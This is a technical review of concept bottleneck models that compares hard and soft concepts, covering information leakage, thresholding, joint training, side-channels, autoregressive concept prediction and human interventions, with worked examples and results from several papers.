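As the number of draws grows, the average approaches 0.5 + 0.19 × (fur − tail), where "fur" and "tail" are the original scores. The averaged model therefore compares the two scores, as the soft model did. Its answers are almost always right, even though its outputs stay close to 0.5, at about 0.52 for cats and 0.48 for dogs.

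The result is different if the label predictor was trained only on true concepts. These are (1, 1) for every animal, so it learns to output 0.5 for (1, 1) and has no examples that connect (1, 0) with cats or (0, 1) with dogs. Its random starting weights may lead it to give the two combinations slightly different outputs, but these differences are as likely to favour the wrong animal as the right one, so averaging more draws doesn't help.

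Results for soft models also suggest that independent training limits leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that independently trained soft models lost more accuracy on CUB than other soft models when concepts were missing from training. This would be expected if the other models used leaked information to make up for the missing concepts.

Binary values still add protection against leakage after independent training, because a label predictor trained on zeros and ones also responds to fractions. If a concept's weight in a logistic regression is 2, changing its score from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the label's logit by 0.2. Thresholding removes that change, but averaging over draws doesn't.

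Averaging can therefore leak even in an independently trained model if the true concepts are somewhat informative. In the earlier example, the concept predictor recognises the animal but can't detect its fur, so the correct probability of "fur" is 0.95 for every cat and 0.70 for every dog. A label predictor trained on the true annotations gives "cat" a probability of 0.95/1.65 = 0.58 when fur is visible and 0.05/0.35 = 0.14 when it isn't.

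The averaged output for a cat is 0.95 × 0.58 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.55. For a dog it is 0.70 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.14 = 0.45. With enough draws, the model identifies every animal, whereas the true annotations allow only 62.5% accuracy. Thresholding sets "fur" to 1 for both animals, so the model always outputs "cat" and is right for half of the photographs.

In this example, nothing was trained jointly and all the probabilities were correct. The extra information comes from the averaging step, which lets the concept predictor's confidence affect the label. The strongest protection is therefore to threshold each concept to a single value and train the concept and label predictors independently, but this also discards genuine uncertainty that might have improved the prediction.

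### Mistakes that signal the label

Thresholding offers less protection when both predictors train together. Small differences between scores can no longer carry extra information about the label, but joint training can still flip a concept from 1 to 0 or back. Suppose the animal classifier uses thresholded concepts and is trained jointly with a gradient estimator that handles binary values. Training could lower the "tail" score for dogs from 0.9 to 0.49, just under the cut-off. Dogs then become (1, 0) and cats stay (1, 1), so the label predictor can separate them perfectly.

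The false "tail" values raise the average concept loss by about 0.30 and can lower the label loss by almost 0.69, which reduces the joint loss whenever λ, the weight of the concept loss, is below about 2.3. The code in the soft scores reduced the joint loss up to a λ of about 5.8, so signalling through mistakes raises the concept loss more relative to the drop in label loss. At λ = 0.01, however, the higher concept loss adds only 0.003 to the joint loss. These figures again come from an illustration, so they show that joint training can reward such mistakes, but not how often real networks make them.

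This kind of code is easier to notice than one in soft scores. The scores (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9) both round to the true concepts, whereas a person looking at a photograph of a dog can see that "no tail" is false. But if the person intervenes by correcting "tail" to 1, the concepts become (1, 1) and the model wrongly outputs "cat".

Average accuracy can hide the problem when the list of concepts is longer. Suppose a bird model uses eight of its 112 concepts to encode the species and predicts the other 104 perfectly. Each of the eight would be wrong in about half of the photographs, so the average per-concept accuracy would be 1 − 4/112 = 96.4%, almost the same as the 96.6% of Koh and colleagues' independent model. The accuracy of each individual concept would reveal the code. The all-concepts accuracy would too, because the model would get at least one concept wrong in almost every photograph.

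Sequential training can also produce leakage through mistakes, although it doesn't reward the concept predictor for making them. Suppose a concept predictor misses the tail in 30% of dog photographs and 5% of cat photographs. A label predictor trained on the thresholded outputs will treat "no tail" as evidence for "dog" and reach 62.5% accuracy. The true concepts are (1, 1) for both animals, so they allow only 50%. Under independent training, the label predictor would not have learned this pattern.

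### A proposed remedy for hard leakage

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that hard models leak through irrelevant concepts. Its evidence is Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that adding meaningless binary concepts makes label predictions more accurate. As explained above, that experiment shows that a list of bits can hold a lot of information, but not that any bit carries information beyond the value of its concept.

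Sun and colleagues' SupCBM has no trained label predictor. A language model lists the visible parts of each class and describes their shape, colour or size, and a fixed table records which of these concepts belong to which class. A class's score is the sum of its concepts' predicted probabilities, so a concept shared by two classes adds the same amount to both scores and can't separate them. If cats and dogs both had only the concepts "fur" and "tail", they would always tie, whatever extra information the concept probabilities encoded.

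The fixed table cannot learn to read codes in the concept scores, as a flexible label predictor could. But SupCBM passes on probabilities, so it is a soft model as defined here. Its concept predictor also trains partly on the label, with weights of 0.3 on the label loss and 0.7 on the concept loss. If only one class has a concept, the score for that concept can therefore still carry extra information about the class.

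To test for leakage, Sun and colleagues removed the most important concepts from trained models and measured how fast accuracy fell. They reasoned that a leaking model would lose accuracy more slowly, because the remaining concepts would still carry information about the label. They compared SupCBM with LaBo, which also gets its concepts from a language model, and with a linear model whose "concepts" were random.

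With the top 10% of concepts removed, the random model still had an accuracy of about 20% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, and about 90% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest. The comparison included no thresholded model, so it doesn't measure leakage in hard models. A model with overlapping concepts could also keep its accuracy without any leakage. For instance, if "striped wings" is removed, "striped back" may identify the same birds.

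### Discarding information at the last step

A hard model removes extra information only just before the label predictor, so the scores the network computes may still contain a lot of it. For this reason, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* calls hard models an "ad-hoc" information bottleneck. In a standard information bottleneck, the training objective penalises a representation for holding unwanted information. Here the representation is Z_j, the continuous value from which the model predicts concept j, and the unwanted information is I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information Z_j contains about the image X beyond the true concept C_j.

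Ordinary concept training requires Z_j to contain enough information to predict the concept, but not to exclude other information. Thresholding at 0.5 doesn't change what Z_j contains. The paper proposes the minimal CBM, which adds a penalty for this extra information to the loss. It trains Z_j to stay close to a fixed target for each concept value, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent".

The paper measures leakage by leaving some relevant factors out of the concept set. In Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes, the label is an object's shape. The concepts include the object's colour and size, but not the colours of the floor and walls, which the model also needs to determine the label. MPI3D, another synthetic dataset, has a similar design. For CUB, the concepts come from 12 of the 27 attribute groups, chosen at random.

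The leakage figures are the percentage of uncertainty about the omitted factors that the continuous values remove, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The comparison has no plain thresholded model, but it includes two extensions of hard models. One is autoregressive and predicts concepts one after another, and the other is stochastic and models the correlations between concepts.

| Model | Leakage, MPI3D | Leakage, Shapes3D | Leakage, CUB | Label accuracy, MPI3D | Label accuracy, Shapes3D | Label accuracy, CUB |
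| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft CBM | 28.1% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 77.6% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 24.2% | 29.7% | 75.5% |
| Stochastic CBM | 24.3% | 21.8% | 3.6% | 24.2% | 29.7% | 73.5% |
| Minimal CBM, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 24.9% | 30.1% | 73.5% |

The autoregressive and stochastic models, which extend the hard model, have leakage figures no better than the soft model's. But these figures describe the concept values before the model makes them binary, so they don't show what reaches the label predictor. Label accuracy is more informative about that. On the two synthetic datasets, all the models predicted every concept correctly. The soft model used the omitted factors to get nearly every label right, while the autoregressive and stochastic models did no better than the minimal CBM, whose continuous values held no measurable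 information about those factors.

In these two cases the binary step did stop the leakage. This agrees with the limit derived above, since a model that predicts every concept correctly has no errors that could carry extra information about the label. The CUB results are harder to interpret because the autoregressive model lost only about two percentage points compared with the soft model, even though more than half of the attribute groups were missing. The remaining concepts may be enough to identify most species, or the model's mistakes may carry some of the missing information.

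The binary step also made interventions more reliable. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the soft model's label error, and the autoregressive and stochastic models reduced this problem. But their continuous values were no easier to interpret, which matters to anyone who reads a concept's probability as an explanation. On Shapes3D, those values contained information about the scene's orientation, which is irrelevant to the label.

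## How much accuracy does a hard bottleneck cost, and why?

How much accuracy a hard bottleneck loses depends on the soft model it is compared with. In Havasi and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a plain hard model was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the best soft model on bird species and 1.4 points less accurate on the early warning score. But on both tasks it was more accurate than a soft model with the same independent training. Later experiments show little difference between hard and soft values when both models train independently. The large gaps appear when a soft model's label predictor can learn from the concept predictor's outputs.

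### The 2022 results

Havasi and colleagues compared five soft models with a hard one that averages its prediction over 200 draws.

| Model | Birds, label | Birds, all concepts | Warning score, label | Warning score, all concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft independent | 72.8% | 48.1% | 45.9% | 38.7% |
| Soft sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% | 47.6% | 38.7% |
| Soft joint, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 38.7% |
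| Soft joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Soft joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% | 47.9% | 32.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% | 38.7% |

On birds, the hard model beat three of the five soft models, and only the joint models that put little weight on the concept loss did better. With λ = 0.01, the joint model got all 112 concepts right in about one photograph in a thousand. With λ = 0.1, it made no more concept mistakes than the soft independent model by this measure, but its label accuracy was ten points higher. The extra accuracy could come from information about the label encoded in small differences between concept scores, which needn't move any score across 0.5.

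Havasi and colleagues argue that leakage must explain how soft models name so many species correctly despite their concept mistakes. Their own results cast doubt on this. The soft independent model named the right species in 72.8% of the photographs but got every concept right in only 48.1%, and by their account independently trained models don't leak. The hard model also named the right species more often than it got every concept right. Redundancy is a simpler explanation for these two models. The list has far more concepts than are needed to tell 200 species apart, so a prediction with one or two mistakes can still be closer to the right species' list than to any other.

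### Unequal training on birds

In the bird experiment, the hard and soft models differed in more than the form of their concepts. The soft models had a linear label predictor, following Koh and colleagues, while the hard model's label predictor had a hidden layer of 200 units. The soft models also trained for 60 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the hard model for 150. An epoch took a little over 50 seconds for both, so the hard model trained for about two hours and the soft ones for less than one.

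The concept results suggest that such differences matter. The soft independent and hard models started from the same pretrained image network, and both concept predictors learned only to match the annotations. Yet one got every concept right in 48.1% of the photographs and the other in 68.0%. The gap can't come from whether the label predictor later receives fractions or binary values, because that doesn't affect the concept predictors' training. It can't come from leakage either, because neither concept predictor had access to the labels. On the warning score, where both trained for 20 epochs, they tied at 38.7%.

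The extra epochs are a plausible cause, though other training settings may have differed. A small improvement in the concept predictor would be enough. Raising all-concepts accuracy from 48% to 68% requires removing every mistake from a fifth of the photographs. That could take as few as 0.2 fewer mistakes per photograph on average, which is less than 0.2 percentage points of per-concept accuracy over 112 concepts.

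The hard model may lead the soft independent one because its concept predictor is better. If both label predictors name the right species whenever every concept is right, photographs without concept mistakes account for 68.0 of the hard model's 79.5 points of accuracy and 48.1 of the soft model's 72.8. On the remaining photographs, the hard model would then be right 36% of the time and the soft model 48%. This comparison gives no sign that binary values caused the lead. It doesn't show that soft values handle mistakes better either, because the hard model's remaining photographs are probably more difficult.

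It's less clear whether the hidden layer helped. A linear label predictor can already pick the species whose list is closest to the predicted one. If ĉ is the predicted binary list and s is a species' list, they differ in

Σₖ ĉₖ + Σₖ sₖ − 2 Σₖ ĉₖsₖ

concepts. The first sum is the same for every species, so the closest species is the one with the highest value of 2 Σₖ ĉₖsₖ − Σₖ sₖ, which is linear in ĉ. A hidden layer might still improve the answers for lists that match no species exactly.

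The size of the gap also depends on whether the hard model is compared with the replicated soft models or the originals. Koh and colleagues' original independent bird classifier had a label accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 72.8% in the replication. The hard model's lead is 6.7 points over the replication but 3.5 over the original.

The warning-score experiment is a cleaner comparison because all the models in the table trained for 20 epochs and used the same kind of two-layer label predictor. The hard model beat the soft independent one by 0.7 points. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a weakness of independent training that affects both models: the label predictor is trained on true concepts but has to use predicted ones, which contain mistakes. The soft model has the further problem that its label predictor receives fractions only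 at test time.

Sequential training avoids both problems, and the soft sequential model was 1.0 point more accurate than the hard model. That difference could come from the soft values or the training scheme. A hard sequential model, whose label predictor learns from binary predictions, would help separate the two, but Havasi and colleagues didn't include one.

### Comparisons that share a concept predictor

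Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) used the same trained concept predictor for their hard, soft independent and soft sequential models, so concept accuracy can't explain the differences in label accuracy. Their hard model thresholds each concept instead of averaging over draws.

The experiments covered three tasks. The bird task used only 45 of the 112 concepts, to make the set incomplete. The handwritten-digit task used 18 concepts, made by sorting six measurements, such as thickness and slant, into small, medium and large. The intensive-care task was to predict whether a patient would recover or die, using 18 concepts based on organ-failure scores. The table gives label accuracy with the Entropy-Net, a neural network that also produces logical rules as explanations. The joint model has its own concept predictor.

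| Task | Hard | Soft independent | Soft sequential | Soft joint, λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 46.31% | 45.10% | 52.26% | 98.17% |
| Birds, 45 concepts | 56.07% | 53.74% | 65.23% | 72.26% |
| Intensive care | 82.65% | 82.55% | 83.34% | 83.74% |

The hard model was slightly more accurate than the soft independent one on every task. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo used a decision tree as the label predictor, the hard and soft independent models had identical accuracies. A tree trained on zeros and ones can only split a concept's values at a cut-off between 0 and 1, typically 0.5, so it thresholds the probabilities itself.

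The sequential model was up to nine points more accurate than the hard one, and the joint model was 52 points more accurate on digits. Six coarse measurements don't contain enough information to tell ten digits apart, but joint training let the concept scores encode the missing information. This reduced per-concept accuracy from 89.9% to 83.4%. When λ was 100 instead of 0.1, the joint model's label accuracy was only 56.1%. The hard bottleneck therefore loses accuracy on this task mostly because the concepts never contained the information needed to identify the digits.

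No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to change only whether the concepts are hard or soft while keeping both networks and their training fixed. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, reporting label accuracies for hard and soft concepts under independent and joint training.

| Dataset | Hard independent | Soft independent | Hard joint | Soft joint |
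| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | 64.4% | 63.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| AwA2 | 83.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 87.6% |

Under independent training, the hard model's class accuracy was 0.5 points higher than the soft model's on CUB (birds) and 1.6 points lower on AwA2 (other animals). Under joint training, it was 5.8 points lower on CUB and 2.3 points lower on AwA2. Within each dataset, all four models had the same per-concept accuracy, 95.6% for CUB and 97.9% for AwA2.

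These figures may not come from a single set of runs. Galliamov and colleagues explain that they printed previously published values for existing models after checking that their own runs agreed to within one standard deviation. The figures for CUB are also far below those from 2022, and training length may be one reason. In a separate test, the soft joint model's label accuracy rose from 70.8% after 100 epochs to 79.5% after 1,000, while per-concept accuracy hardly changed. That gain is larger than any gap between hard and soft models in the table. (They describe 1,000 epochs as the schedule of Havasi and colleagues, whose own table lists between 60 and 210 for birds.)

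Galliamov and colleagues also propose a penalty on the information that concept values hold about the image. On CUB, one version of it raised the hard independent model's accuracy from 64.4% to 69.1%, but the soft independent model's only from 63.9% to 64.6%. This difference is hard to attribute to binary values, because independent training can give both models the same pair of networks, so one would expect more similar gains. Details of training may therefore matter as much as the form of the concepts.

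### Uncertainty that thresholding discards

The accuracy gaps between hard and soft models can have three causes, and the first is thresholding. Suppose a label y is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present (y = c₁ OR c₂). For some photograph, the concept predictor gives each concept a probability of 0.4, and the two are independent given the photograph. Thresholding turns both into 0, so the model predicts y = 0. But if the concept probabilities are correct, both concepts are absent in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of such photographs, so the model is wrong on the other 64%.

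A hard model that averages over draws gets this right. It draws (0, 0) 36% of the time and at least one present concept the rest of the time, so its averaged probability for y = 1 approaches 0.64. A soft model can also get it right, since a linear label predictor for this rule only has to check whether the two values sum to more than about 0.5.

The loss in accuracy can grow with the number of concepts. If any one of ten warning signs is enough for an alarm, and each is independently present with probability 0.1, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Thresholding turns each 0.1 into a zero, so the label predictor receives the same input as if all ten signs were certainly absent.

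Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve the problem in general. A cut-off of 0.3 would give the right answer for the OR rule with two probabilities of 0.4. But if the label is 1 only when both concepts are present, the same cut-off makes the model predict y = 1, even though the probability that y = 1 is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The best cut-off depends on how the concepts determine the label, and a label with many classes may depend on the same concept in several ways.

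Averaging recovers this loss only if the probabilities are accurate. If an overconfident concept predictor outputs 0.05 instead of 0.4, the averaged probability for the OR rule is about 0.10, and the model again predicts 0. Averaging also lets the concept predictor's confidence influence the label, which can allow leakage again. The experiments above don't measure how much accuracy is lost to thresholding alone, because Havasi and colleagues only averaged and Ragkousis and Parbhoo only thresholded.

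### Correlations that the concept predictor ignores

The 0.64 in the example depends on the two concepts being independent given the photograph. If they never occur together, as with "fur" and "scales", the probability that at least one is present is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If they always occur together, it is 0.4, and the right prediction is y = 0. The separate probabilities are 0.4 in all three cases, so they don't determine the answer.

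A standard concept predictor outputs a probability for each concept but no information about how the concepts depend on each other. A hard model that samples from these probabilities therefore samples each concept independently, as if p(c|x) were the product of the individual probabilities. Havasi and colleagues say this is why their plain hard model loses accuracy even with a complete concept set.

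An example with three imaginary bird species shows the effect on whole lists. The concept predictor can't determine which of the three a bird belongs to, and correctly gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Species | Probability | Crest | Striped wing | White tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the concept | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

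All three concepts are more likely present than absent, so thresholding gives (1, 1, 1), which matches none of the species. Species A's list, (1, 1, 0), is the most likely to be the true one. Drawing each concept separately gives (1, 1, 1) more often than any other combination, and 55% of all draws match no species. The label predictor learned only from real species' lists, so its outputs for draws that match no species depend on how it generalises.

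The problem gets worse when species differ in many concepts. If the model gives equal probability to two species that differ in 20 concepts, each of those concepts has a probability of 0.5. A draw then matches either species' real list only about once in 524,000 times, so all 200 draws will almost always be mixtures. A mixture usually still resembles these two species more than it resembles others, which limits the loss in label accuracy.

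Sequential or joint training lets a soft model compensate, because its label predictor can learn from examples that the values (0.7, 0.7, 0.6) most often belong to species A, even though no bird has fractional concepts. The predictor then learns something about how the concepts correlate without a model of those correlations. A hard label predictor trained only on true concepts cannot learn this way.

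Havasi and colleagues attribute the whole remaining gap on both tasks in the 2022 experiments to this cause. The unequal training on CUB makes that attribution uncertain there. It is more convincing for the warning score, because the concepts determine the label and several of them are different severities of the same abnormality, such as mild and severe hypotension. The autoregressive concept predictor, which models the correlations, was about two points more accurate than the plain hard model on each task.

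### Information missing from the concepts

An incomplete concept set causes a loss that neither averaging nor a better model of correlations can remove. Even if a hard model predicts every concept correctly, its label predictor lacks I(Y;X|C), the information about the label that the image contains and the concepts don't. A soft model can pass on some of this information through its fractional concept values, so leakage can be useful when concepts are missing.

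Havasi and colleagues measure how much is missing with a completeness score:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X).

The numerator is the information that the true concepts provide about the label, and the denominator is the information that the concepts and the input provide together. The two differ by I(Y;X|C). A score of 1 means that the input adds no information about the label beyond the concepts, and a score of 0 means that the concepts provide none. In a dataset of cats and dogs that all have fur and tails, the concepts "fur" and "tail" score 0.

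A high completeness score doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Suppose that 200 equally common species form 100 pairs, and the two species in each pair share the same concepts. A photograph always identifies the species, which takes 7.64 bits. The concepts identify only the pair, which takes 6.64 bits, so their completeness is 6.64/7.64 = 0.87. But a label predictor that receives only the true concepts has to guess between the two species in a pair, so it is right half the time.

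The 2022 bird results show almost none of this loss because they use species-level concepts. Saralajew and colleagues reached 37.5% accuracy with concepts for individual photographs, which suggests that the loss could be large there. Doubtful annotations seem to explain little of the mismatch between the species-level and photograph-level lists. When the researchers kept only the annotations that the crowdworkers had marked as definite, about 55% of the total, agreement with the species-level lists rose from about 82% to only 84%.

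### A side-channel for the missing information

Havasi and colleagues propose to give a hard model a separate place for information that the named concepts lack. Their side-channel consists of L latent concepts, z = (z₁, …, z_L), which are binary but have no names or annotations. The concept predictor outputs probabilities for both c and z, and the label predictor receives both. Training maximises

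log p(c|x) + log E[p(y|c,z)], with z drawn from p(z|x).

The first term trains the named concepts to match their annotations. The second trains the latent concepts to help predict the label alongside the true concepts. Since the label predictor already receives the true concepts, the latent ones help most by adding information that the true concepts lack. The label loss doesn't train the named concepts' probabilities, so it doesn't push them to encode the label.

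After training, a user can make predictions with or without the side-channel. With it, the model averages its predictions over samples of c and z drawn from the image. This suits tasks where accuracy matters most and a partial explanation is enough. Without it, the label must rest on the named concepts alone, so the model needs values of z that depend only on c. Havasi and colleagues train a small network to estimate p(z|c), which avoids having to search the dataset at every prediction for all training examples with the same concepts and average their latent values.

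Comparing the two kinds of prediction also yields an estimate of completeness. Each information term is the label's entropy minus the model's average log loss. The model receives the true concepts for both terms, but its latent values are predicted from those concepts for I(Y;C) and from the image for I(Y;C,X). If the side-channel misses useful information in the image, the estimate of I(Y;C,X) is too small and the concept set looks more complete than it is.

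To test the method, Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concept groups. They used 20 latent concepts for the warning score and 100 for birds, because more brought no significant improvement. With the side-channel, the hard model matched the label accuracy of a soft joint model trained on the same groups. Without the side-channel, its accuracy matched that of a hard model trained without one. They conclude that the latent concepts hold precisely the information that the soft model leaks.

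The soft joint model in this comparison used λ = 1, which made it an easier baseline to match. With all the bird concepts, it was 7.3 points less accurate than the soft joint model with λ = 0.1. The hard models in this test also had autoregressive concept predictors. The experiment shows that a side-channel can recover much of the accuracy lost to missing concepts, but not that hard models with a side-channel match the strongest soft models. Even when two models are equally accurate, they may use different information.

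Estimated completeness rose towards 1 as the models received more concept groups. On birds, it reached 1 before accuracy at predicting species from the true concepts peaked. Havasi and colleagues explain this with features that a photograph doesn't show. For example, belly colour may distinguish two species even when the bird's belly is hidden in the image. Adding "belly colour" then doesn't make the concepts more complete relative to the image, but it helps once a person supplies the true value.

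Koh and colleagues warned that a side-channel might make interventions useless, because the label predictor could read the label from it and ignore corrected concepts. The bird model's 100 latent concepts had more than enough capacity to encode the species. In the 2022 tests, however, interventions on the warning score worked as well as in a model trained on all concepts without a side-channel. On birds, interventions on one or two concept groups were less effective than in that model, but they soon became as effective as more groups were corrected.

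The extra accuracy still comes from unnamed values. Ragkousis and Parbhoo object that the latent concepts are difficult to interpret and may overlap with the known ones, so the side-channel solves only part of the problem. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) keeps a side-channel but regularises it so that predictions rely on the named concepts first. It also proposes a measure of interpretability for models whose predictions partly depend on the side-channel. One of its tasks uses small clothing images in which T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all share the concept "tops", so the named concepts alone can't separate them.

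## How does predicting concepts one after another recover accuracy?

A plain hard model loses accuracy partly because it draws each concept without regard to the others. An autoregressive concept predictor draws them one at a time, each based on the input and the concepts already drawn. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, this raised the hard model's label accuracy by about two percentage points on both tasks. Correcting one concept can also change the model's predictions for others. However, the model takes longer to train and run, and its results can depend on the order of the concepts.

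### Concepts that exclude each other

Havasi and colleagues give "fur" and "scales" as an example of concepts that can't occur together. Suppose every animal in a dataset has exactly one of the two, and a photograph is so blurred that each has a probability of 0.5. A plain hard model draws the two concepts separately, so it produces each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. Half of its draws are therefore impossible, because they give the animal both concepts (1, 1) or neither (0, 0).

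An autoregressive predictor draws "fur" first. The probability of "scales" then becomes 0 if the draw is 1, and 1 if the draw is 0. The only possible results are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each occurs half of the time. Both models give each concept a probability of 0.5 and differ only in how they combine the concepts.

The general form is the chain rule of probability:

log p(c|x) = Σₖ log p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

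This equation holds for any distribution over concept lists, so it allows any pattern of correlations between concepts. The plain predictor uses p(cₖ|x) for every concept, without conditioning on the earlier concepts c₁, …, cₖ₋₁.

The same effect occurs with a longer list, as in the previous section's example of three imaginary bird species. Species A has the list (1, 1, 0) for crest, striped wing and white tail, B has (1, 0, 1) and C has (0, 1, 1), with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A chain samples a crest with probability 0.7. Given a crest, it samples a striped wing with probability 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, and given both, it never samples a white tail. It produces A's list 0.7 × 0.57 = 40% of the time and the other two lists 30% of the time each, while 55% of the plain model's samples matched no species.

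The same example shows why a chain can improve all-concepts accuracy without improving per-concept accuracy. Thresholding predicts (1, 1, 1) for every bird, so it always gets exactly one concept wrong and never gets the whole list right. Predicting A's list gets 1.2 concepts wrong on average but gets the whole list right 40% of the time. Thresholding each concept's own probability maximizes per-concept accuracy, and it doesn't require a chain.

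### How the chain learns and predicts

The method comes from multi-label classification, where one item can have several labels, such as the tags on a news article. The simplest approach trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. In 2009, Jesse Read and others proposed linking these classifiers in a chain, so that each one also receives the outputs of the classifiers before it. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) reviews the dozens of variants that followed. In a CBM, the concepts take the place of these labels.

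For the early warning score, Havasi and colleagues use a network that turns the patient's data into 100 hidden values. Each of the 22 concepts has its own small network, which receives those values and all earlier concepts. The bird model works the same way, with 112 small networks that receive the output of a large image network.

During training, each small network receives the true values of the earlier concepts from the training data, so the model can calculate every term of the sum above without sampling. The label predictor trains separately on the true concepts, as in the plain hard model.

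At prediction time, the true concept values aren't available, so the model uses its own draws. It draws a value for the first concept, uses it to find the probability of the second, and continues through the last concept. As in the plain hard model, the label prediction is an average over 200 lists of drawn values.

Original classifier chains instead take the more probable value at each step. This is fast but can miss the most probable list. In a three-label example from Read and colleagues, this method arrives at a list with probability 0.268, although another list has probability 0.288. Finding the most probable list for certain can require checking all 2^K combinations of K concepts, which is about 4 million for 22 concepts and 5 × 10³³ for 112. Sampling avoids this search because the label predictor needs a representative set of lists, not the single most probable one.

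### What the chain gained

The table gives Havasi and colleagues' results for the two kinds of hard model.

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, label | Warning score, all concepts | Warning score, label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

On the warning score, the autoregressive model also beat every soft model, the best of which reached 48.0%. On birds, it came within a percentage point of the best soft model's label accuracy and predicted all the concepts correctly far more often.

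The warning-score comparison is again fairer than the one on birds, where the autoregressive model trained for 200 epochs and the plain one for 150. On both tasks, the autoregressive model also had an extra network for each concept. Neither comparison includes a model with these extra networks but no access to earlier concepts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from modelling correlations.

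Predicting concepts in a chain could also help by adding computation, because later classifiers can use earlier predictions as features. Read and colleagues give the example of a label that is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. No linear classifier can predict this label from the two bits alone. But if an earlier classifier has predicted whether at least one bit is 1, a linear classifier can subtract the two bits from twice that prediction and get the right answer. Read and colleagues add that these connections become less useful when the individual classifiers are already powerful.

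The bird results are also partly due to the concepts being set at the species level, so all birds of one species share the same list. Once the first few draws have narrowed the options to one species, the remaining concepts are determined. This would explain why the model got every concept right almost as often as it got the species right.

If each species has its own list of concepts, sampling a whole list amounts to sampling a species. The averaged label prediction for a species is then close to the probability that an ordinary classifier would assign to it. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network classified 82.5% of the birds correctly, less than one percentage point more than the autoregressive model. The autoregressive model may therefore recover accuracy on birds by identifying the species and then outputting its list.

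Galliamov and colleagues object that sequential prediction "compromises concept disentanglement", meaning that predictions for different concepts become harder to separate. The model may predict "white tail" because of the tail in the photograph or because of the value it drew earlier for "crest".

Later measurements of the accuracy gain vary widely. Galliamov and colleagues report label accuracy on birds of 76.1% for the autoregressive model and 64.4% for the hard independent model. On AwA2, the other animal dataset, the figures are 88.4% and 83.6%. Average per-concept accuracy was the same for both models on each dataset. As with their other figures, differences in training may account for part of the 11.7-point gap on birds. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) found a gain of only 1.5 points on birds and a small loss on everyday images.

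### How one correction changes other concepts

In a plain hard model, an intervention changes only the concept a person corrects. If the person sets "scales" to 1 for the blurred animal, the model still draws "fur" with probability 0.5, so half of its lists contain both.

If the person corrects the first concept in a chain, the rest adjust automatically. With "fur" set to 0, every draw of "scales" is 1. Correcting a later concept is harder because the model has already drawn the earlier ones. Havasi and colleagues solve this with importance sampling, which draws from a convenient distribution and then weights the draws to match the desired one.

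The model goes through the concepts in order. It draws the uncorrected ones as usual and sets the corrected ones to the person's values. Each list then gets a weight equal to the probability that the model would have given to the corrections, given the concepts drawn before them. If I is the set of corrected concepts and ĉₖ is the person's value for concept k, the weight of list m is

wₘ = Πₖ∈I p(cₖ = ĉₖ | x, c₁⁽ᵐ⁾, …, cₖ₋₁⁽ᵐ⁾),

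and the prediction is the weighted average Σₘ wₘ p(y|c⁽ᵐ⁾) / Σₘ wₘ.

Suppose the person sets "scales" to 1. About 100 of the 200 lists have "fur" = 1, for which the model gives scales a probability of 0, so these lists get a weight of 0. The other 100 have "fur" = 0, for which it gives scales a probability of 1, so they get a weight of 1. Only the lists without fur count towards the prediction. Correcting the second concept therefore also lowers the probability of the first, "fur", from about 0.5 to 0, as Bayes' rule requires.

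The method works less well when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose it gives "fur" a probability of 0.99 for a lizard, and a person again sets "scales" to 1. On average, only two of the 200 lists have "fur" = 0, and the prediction rests almost entirely on those two. The chance that none of the 200 lists has "fur" = 0 is 13% (0.99 to the power of 200).

A real network would give "scales" a small probability after "fur" = 1, perhaps 0.0001, rather than exactly 0. If all 200 lists have fur, they all get this tiny weight, and dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it out. The model then predicts the label from lists with both fur and scales. More draws make this less likely but take longer. Drawing "scales" before "fur" would avoid the problem here, but not when someone corrects "fur" instead.

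### What corrections did to accuracy

Havasi and colleagues measured label accuracy as they replaced more groups of predicted concepts with their true values. The soft sequential and soft joint models quickly became less accurate and still mispredicted labels after every concept was replaced. The soft independent model and both hard models improved, and the autoregressive model did best on both tasks.

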